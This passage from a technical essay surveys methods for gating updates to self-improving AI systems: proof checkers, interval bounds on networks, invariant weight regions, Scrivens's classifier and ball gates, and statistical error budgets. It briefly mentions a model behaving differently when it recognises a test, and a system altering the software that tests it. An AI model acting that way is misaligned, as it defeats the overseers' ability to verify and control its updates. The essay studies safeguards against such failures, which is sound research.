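Repairing a faulty checker is an exception, because someone outside the system has to make the repair, as Lean's developers did. A checker with a soundness bug may accept a false fidelity claim as readily as a true one, so its approval is not evidence that the claim is true. This is a problem even though the repaired version accepts less than the old one and so should be easy to approve by this test.

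Software methods therefore solve only part of the problem of a replaceable checker. Milawa shows that a program can replace its checker repeatedly without losing its guarantee, as long as the logic stays the same. Software engineers have no formal method to offer AI developers for deciding whether to accept stronger axioms or looser specifications, because they too leave those decisions to people. Such changes are rare in ordinary software, where a team may use the same logic for decades. A self-improving system could propose them far more often, with arguments that its developers find hard to follow.

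## Retrained networks: bounds and statistical tests in place of program proofs

Most changes to an AI model leave its program text, its checker and its logic alone. Training changes only the weights, so it doesn't raise the problem of a system that approves its own new checker. But the methods for proving programs correct are of little use for checking the new weights. Engineers can partly substitute for these proofs by calculating bounds on a network's outputs, or by testing a sample of its behaviour and limiting how often the tests lead to a wrong conclusion.

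### Why retraining isn't a patch

In each training step, an algorithm measures the network's error on some examples, works out which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves it slightly that way. A single step can therefore change the whole network. The network's layers also have no contracts like the one between `next` and `append`. Proof repair for programs starts from the parts that didn't change, but retraining may leave no part unchanged.

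A proof also needs a specification, and nobody has a formula for "gives sound medical advice". Researchers therefore choose properties that they can state about particular inputs. The most common is local robustness, which requires the network to give an acceptable answer for every input in a small region around a chosen one. For example, a classifier might have to label a photograph "stop sign" after any change of up to 1 per cent in each pixel's brightness. A proof of this property assumes that the original photograph's label is correct, and it doesn't cover photographs that aren't close to one of the chosen ones.

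### Pushing ranges through a network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how such proofs work:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
s  = h1 - h2 - 0.5
```

The network outputs "stop sign" if s is greater than 0. Suppose the chosen input is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1. The verifier replaces each number with a range and calculates forwards, layer by layer.

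| Quantity | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| x2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| h1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| h2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| s | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The whole calculated range of s lies above 0, so no permitted attack can change the answer. The range is wider than the true one because the verifier combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. These can't occur together, since the first needs x1 = 0.9 and the second needs x1 = 1.1.

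Suppose retraining changes the constant 0.5 to 0.7. The true range of s becomes 0.1 to 0.5, so the network is still robust, but the calculated range is −0.1 to 0.7, so the proof fails. Like the update gates for programs, the method is sound but incomplete.

The excess grows as the ranges pass through more layers. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies such bounds to agents that learn by trial and error, says this limits the size of the change it can certify. Much of the excess comes from neurons whose input could be either positive or negative, because max(0, x) could then return either x or 0, and the verifier has to allow for both. An exact verifier can split the problem into cases, but 50 such neurons give 2^50 combinations, about 10^15. Practical verifiers use bounds to rule out most of them.

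Researchers still compare methods on small networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) used image classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons, which have fewer than a million weights. Researchers have verified larger networks, but a language model with 7 billion weights is thousands of times larger than these classifiers. Even one small image can require many proofs. If an attacker may change any three pixels of a 784-pixel image, there are about 80 million possible sets of pixels, although one proof can cover many of them.

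### Reusing an old proof

According to *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), most verifiers start every task from scratch. Das and colleagues study one way to avoid this. After a successful proof, the verifier stores a template, which is a set of ranges for the values at a middle layer that always lead to an acceptable output. In the example, s is at least 0.01 whenever h1 is at least 1.25 and h2 is at most 0.74. If another input's ranges at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can stop there.

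A template is a little like a contract between two parts of the network. If retraining changed only the first layer, the verifier could recalculate the ranges of h1 and h2 and compare them with the template. But retraining usually changes the later layers too, and then the verifier has to prove the template again.

Templates save time only if enough queries match them. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2, each match avoids five-sevenths of the work. Suppose making and checking templates adds 10 per cent to the total work. If 60 per cent of queries match, verification runs about 1.5 times as fast as without templates. If only 10 per cent match, it runs slightly slower. Das and colleagues found that match rates vary widely between networks and training methods. Their tool estimates in advance whether templates will help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous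 way of using them.

Their study covers many questions about one network, though earlier work also reused templates on copies with rounded weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps the network fixed too. It records combinations of neuron states that the solver has ruled out and reuses them for closely related questions. The warm-starting paper reports gains even when the network changes, but it is a proof of concept, and its solver had not been compared with the best available ones for this task.

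These methods make some new proofs cheaper. None guarantees that a proof for the old weights will help with the new ones.

### Proving a region of weights safe

Engineers can also do the proof before retraining. They look for a region of weights in which every network meets the specification, then confine training to it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain.

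In the small network, let the last line be s = a·h1 − b·h2 − 0.5, where a and b are weights that start at 1. If training may move each weight by up to 0.04, the lowest possible s is 0.96 × 1.3 − 1.04 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.02, so every network in this region is robust for the chosen input. If training produces a = 1.1 and b = 0.98, the gate moves a back to 1.04 and accepts the result.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or training algorithm, so it holds even if someone chooses the data maliciously. It also holds for any number of updates, because the region is an invariant. If a model has to keep several earlier skills, the updates must stay where the regions for those skills overlap.

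Finding the largest such region is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search among simple shapes such as boxes. They tested the method on image classification, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages, and report that it kept models from forgetting earlier tasks at least as well as methods without guarantees.

In their experiments, the specification limited the share of wrong answers on an earlier task. Because that share is an average, a model could stay within a 5 per cent limit while all its errors fell on one group of users. They also have only a sample of the task, so the true average is unknown and the guarantee has a small probability of failing. *SafeAdapt* uses the same kind of region, but its specification lists the unsafe actions in each situation. Somebody has to supply that list, so the method suits a simulated robot better than a chatbot.

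A fixed region also limits improvement. If a new skill needs a = 1.5, training inside the region cannot produce it. The system then needs a new region around its current weights, and perhaps another after that.

### Two conditions for endless updating

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can let a system improve indefinitely while the total risk stays bounded. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its claims are weaker than they look, but it states the problem precisely.

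Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposed update if that update is unsafe, and let a_n be the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens requires that:

- the sum of all the δ_n is finite;
- the sum of all the a_n is infinite.

A gate that keeps δ_n at 0.01 forever fails the first condition, because about 10 of every 1,000 unsafe proposals would get through. The second condition rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything. Every safe update counts as useful under this condition, even one that improves nothing.

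Scrivens then considers classifier gates, which score each update and accept those with high scores. If unsafe updates can receive any score that safe updates can, then a_n is at most C × δ_n^β, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. For example, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the means are one standard deviation apart. The bound then holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3. If δ_n = 1/n², a_n is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than 10 over infinitely many updates, so the gate meets the first condition but fails the second.

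The theorem assumes that the two curves don't change over time, that weights vary continuously, and that δ_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1. Scrivens concedes that a classifier might meet both conditions if δ_n falls more slowly.

### Why a million updates yield 87

Scrivens calculates the best any classifier gate can do for a fixed number of updates. One example has a million proposals, a total risk budget of 1, and curves one standard deviation apart.

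1. The best plan spreads the budget evenly, so each unsafe update may have a one-in-a-million chance of acceptance.
2. To achieve this, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score.
3. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe score, and only about 87 safe updates in a million score so high.

Even if all one million proposals are safe, the gate therefore accepts about 87 of them on average. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that proves safety.

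The result depends heavily on the separation. The same calculation gives about 2,950 updates for a separation of two standard deviations and about 226,000 for four. Scrivens measured separations below 0.1 in three simulated control tasks, but those gates accepted or rejected controllers without fully testing them. In a related comparison, two gates that could run the full safety simulation accepted nothing unsafe.

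More testing can also increase the separation when the curves overlap because each measurement is noisy. Averaging 23 independent measurements gives a separation of about 4.8 and raises the ceiling above 500,000. Repeating the test won't help if it measures the wrong thing. In practice, the quality of the evidence therefore limits such gates more than the number of updates does.

### The ball verifier

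The gate that Scrivens recommends checks how far new weights are from weights already shown to be safe, instead of scoring updates. It needs the safety margin m of the safe weights, such as the smallest distance between a robot and any obstacle, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the outcome can change per unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts new weights that lie within a ball of radius r = m/L around the safe ones.

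In one simulation, a robot controlled by 240 weights stayed at least 0.326 units from every obstacle. Dividing this distance by L = 44.57, the limit on how far the robot's path moves per unit of change in the weights, gives a radius of 0.0073. A change smaller than this moves the path by less than 0.326 units, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. Checking the size of a change took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a simulation. The argument covers only the routes in the specification, and it fails if the value used for L is too low. Scrivens estimated L in this run from random changes to the weights, but calculated proven values for other tests, with controllers of up to 17,408 weights.

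The ball rule escapes the limit on classification because somebody has found a region without unsafe updates. None of the weights inside the ball is unsafe, so the overlap assumption is false there. Scrivens presents the ball as proof that verification escapes the limit, but the ball rule is itself a yes-or-no rule about weights, so a theorem about every such rule would have to cover it.

The comparison of 87 with 500,000 also does not account for the size of the updates. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper by Scrivens, reports that the ball for the 240-weight controller accepted about half of all updates when they were some 30 times smaller than those the classifiers judged, and none when they were the same size.

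### What the GPT-2 experiment verified

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, in this case 147,456. The ball gate accepted an estimated 35 per cent of safe updates, and all 50 random changes tested inside the ball were safe.

Scrivens counted any version of the model as safe if its perplexity on held-out text was below 32.6, twice the 16.3 measured after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. A model could meet this standard and still give dangerous instructions or mislead its users.

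The guarantee also depends on L, which Scrivens estimated by changing the weights in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. Training doesn't change the weights in random directions, and it may find a direction in which perplexity rises faster. The estimated L gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment capped changes at 2.53, half the length of the vector of trained weights. Its 50 successes are therefore little evidence that changes are safe out to 97. They are weak evidence even for changes within 2.53, because if one change in 20 were unsafe, a sample of 50 would miss them all about 8 per cent of the time.

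A proven L gives a far smaller ball. Scrivens uses a closed formula to calculate that about 3.5 training steps would fit inside the ball for GPT-2, and about 2.3 for a model with 7 billion weights. Even these figures look optimistic. The derivation requires multiplying each layer's constant by the amount that later layers can amplify a change, but the published radii match a calculation without those factors.

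### Can small steps add up?

When training reaches the edge of a ball, developers can check the current model, measure its margin and draw a new ball around it. The same induction used for update gates shows that the guarantee holds however far the chain of balls extends, provided that every check is sound and every L is high enough.

The companion paper reports such chains. In one simulated robot task, the margin grew as the controller improved. In another, with obstacles, it shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls. The radius fluctuated but fell overall, from 0.084 for the first ball to 0.005 for the last. In one of five runs of that task, the gate accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks, whereas a sound gate would accept none. These runs used an estimate of L.

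Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, for 200 steps. Of these, 158 stayed within the ball and were accepted, while the other 42 needed a new safety check of ten adversarial prompts. By the end, the weights had moved 234 times the radius of one ball, so small steps can add up to a large change. The method is meant to preserve only the property that the safety check tests, and everything else about the model may change.

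A stricter check with 50 prompts rejected 20 of the 49 models it examined, and the final model did not count as safe. Either an unsafe step had passed the ball check or the experiment hadn't undone the rejected steps, and neither is consistent with a guarantee about the model that is left running. The margin is also doubtful. Scrivens set it to 1.0, which seems to be the fraction of prompts that the model passed. A limit that keeps this fraction from falling by 1.0 would still allow the model to fail nearly all of them.

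The risk of error also grows with the number of tests in a chain. If each of 42 checks has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing a bad model, the chance that at least one does so is about 34 per cent.

### An error budget for the whole sequence

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this accumulation of errors. It keeps the principle of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that a system should change itself only when it has good reason to expect an improvement, but replaces the proof with a statistical test. The designers choose a total error probability, say 5 per cent, and give each test a share of it, with the shares never adding up to more than the total.

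One schedule gives test number k a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)):

| Test | Share of the error budget | Total used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.00833 | 0.0333 |
| 3 | 0.00417 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0455 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 |

The total stays below 0.05 however many tests there are, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all but the first and last terms of the sum cancel. The chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most the sum of the chances for each test, so it is at most 5 per cent. A test uses up its share even if the update is rejected, and restarting the system must not reset the count of tests.

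The proposer may try any number of ideas on development data, but it must fix one candidate before anyone draws the test data. Otherwise it could pick whichever candidate happened to do well on that data, and the error probability would no longer be valid.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier with 100 categories. In the first round, the candidate and the current model each classified 25,000 randomly drawn images. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 of them and the current model alone on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. Accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. The next candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development. In the test, it alone was right on 401 images and the current model alone on 405, so the system kept the current model. The demonstration covered only two proposed updates, so it shows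 that the procedure can be carried out but gives little evidence of how it would perform over hundreds.

Later tests have to meet a stricter standard, so they need more observations. By one of the paper's formulas, detecting a gain of one percentage point with 80 per cent probability takes about 203,000 observations at test 1 and 454,000 at test 100. Gains also usually shrink as a system gets better, and detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many observations. If the sample can't grow, the system becomes more likely to miss improvements. In a simulation limited to 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting a particular useful update fell from 24 per cent at test 1 to 5 per cent at test 10.

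Wu and colleagues prove a result similar to Scrivens's. If the amount of evidence in each test has a fixed limit, in a sense they define, the system will accept only finitely many updates. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply to a system that gathers more evidence over time, so not every safe system must stagnate.

### What a statistical certificate leaves out

A certificate of this kind applies to average performance. Suppose an update makes a model more accurate overall but causes a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000. A test with 25,000 questions would include two or three such questions, too few to outweigh the gain. A separate test could check for disastrous answers, but it would need its own specification and its own share of the budget.

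The certificate also applies only to the kind of data used in the test, which in the image experiment was a fixed collection of about 50,000 pictures. It does not cover photographs from another source, or from the same source after that source has changed.

Comparing each candidate with the current model prevents one form of gradual decline. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 research on this problem, called bio-creep, in updates to medical software. If regulators approve any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last, ten approvals could lower accuracy by ten points. A gate that requires an improvement each time avoids this decline, with 95 per cent probability in the example above, but only in the score it measures.

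The system must not be able to change the software that runs the tests and tracks the budget. The method therefore needs a fixed outer layer, as the tool-building and proof-writing agents do.

### When the learner outgrows its data

A system can also change how it learns, for example by adding layers or storing more information. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when such changes make performance on training examples an unreliable guide to performance on new cases.

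In their example, a learner separates two classes of numbers with a polynomial and may raise the degree whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten different numbers, even labels chosen by coin flips, so a perfect score on those ten numbers is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way, which is 10 for polynomials of degree 9.

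Wang and colleagues prove that learning from examples keeps its general guarantee if and only if the set of all rules the system could ever reach has limited capacity, measured for example by VC dimension. Limiting each version's capacity separately isn't enough. Even if each version contains just one rule, and so has no flexibility, the system may still reach a different rule for every possible labelling and so fit noise by moving from version to version.

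They propose two gates. An update must improve the score on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must stay under a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. The first gate resembles the test in Wu and colleagues' method. The second catches excess capacity, which a series of scores might not reveal.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, which must hold for any data source, and it assumes that examples are drawn independently from a single source that doesn't change. A language model that exceeds the limit loses this general guarantee but won't necessarily fail. Large neural networks can already fit random labels, yet they often do well on new data for reasons this theory doesn't capture. The assumption of an unchanging source is also hard to defend for an agent, because its actions affect the data it sees next.

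### How laboratories approve a successor

AI laboratories approve new models based on evaluations, without a proof of how the models will behave. The evaluations are benchmarks, safety tests and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. Scrivens considers these practices mostly classification, because they use imperfect evidence to sort models as acceptable or unacceptable.

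Lu (2026) argues in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a successor's higher score is not in itself evidence that it will do better in use. Lu asks for fresh tests that compare the old and new systems on the same tasks, a limit on errors over the whole series of decisions, and an allowance for the difference between tests and real use. If a new model scores 3 points higher, but the statistical uncertainty is 1 point and the allowance is 2.5, the evidence doesn't support replacing the old model. Somebody has to justify the allowance independently, which is difficult if a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

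A higher score can also have more than one cause. Lu built a simple agent that repairs small programs. Feedback from failed attempts cut the calls to the checker from 1,094 per repair to about 10, but the agent could solve the same 2,187 problems with or without it. Another change let the agent edit more of each program, which raised the number of solvable problems from 81 to 2,187. Either change could raise the score on a benchmark that limits the number of attempts, but only the second lets the agent find solutions it could not reach before. Safety reviewers would need to know which kind of change raised the score.

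Scrivens accepts that classifier gates may be good enough for a short series of decisions. Suppose a laboratory considers ten successors with a total risk budget of 0.1, and its tests separate safe models from unsafe ones by three standard deviations. By Scrivens's formula, it can approve about 75 per cent of the safe ones. With a separation of one standard deviation, it can approve only 9 per cent. Laboratories cannot readily calculate their own figures, because they have few models known to be unsafe to test.

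If a system updated itself every hour, its gate would have to make 8,760 decisions a year. With the same yearly budget and the better tests, the gate could accept only about 11 per cent of safe updates. To accept more, the system's developers would have to gather stronger evidence for every update or tolerate more risk.
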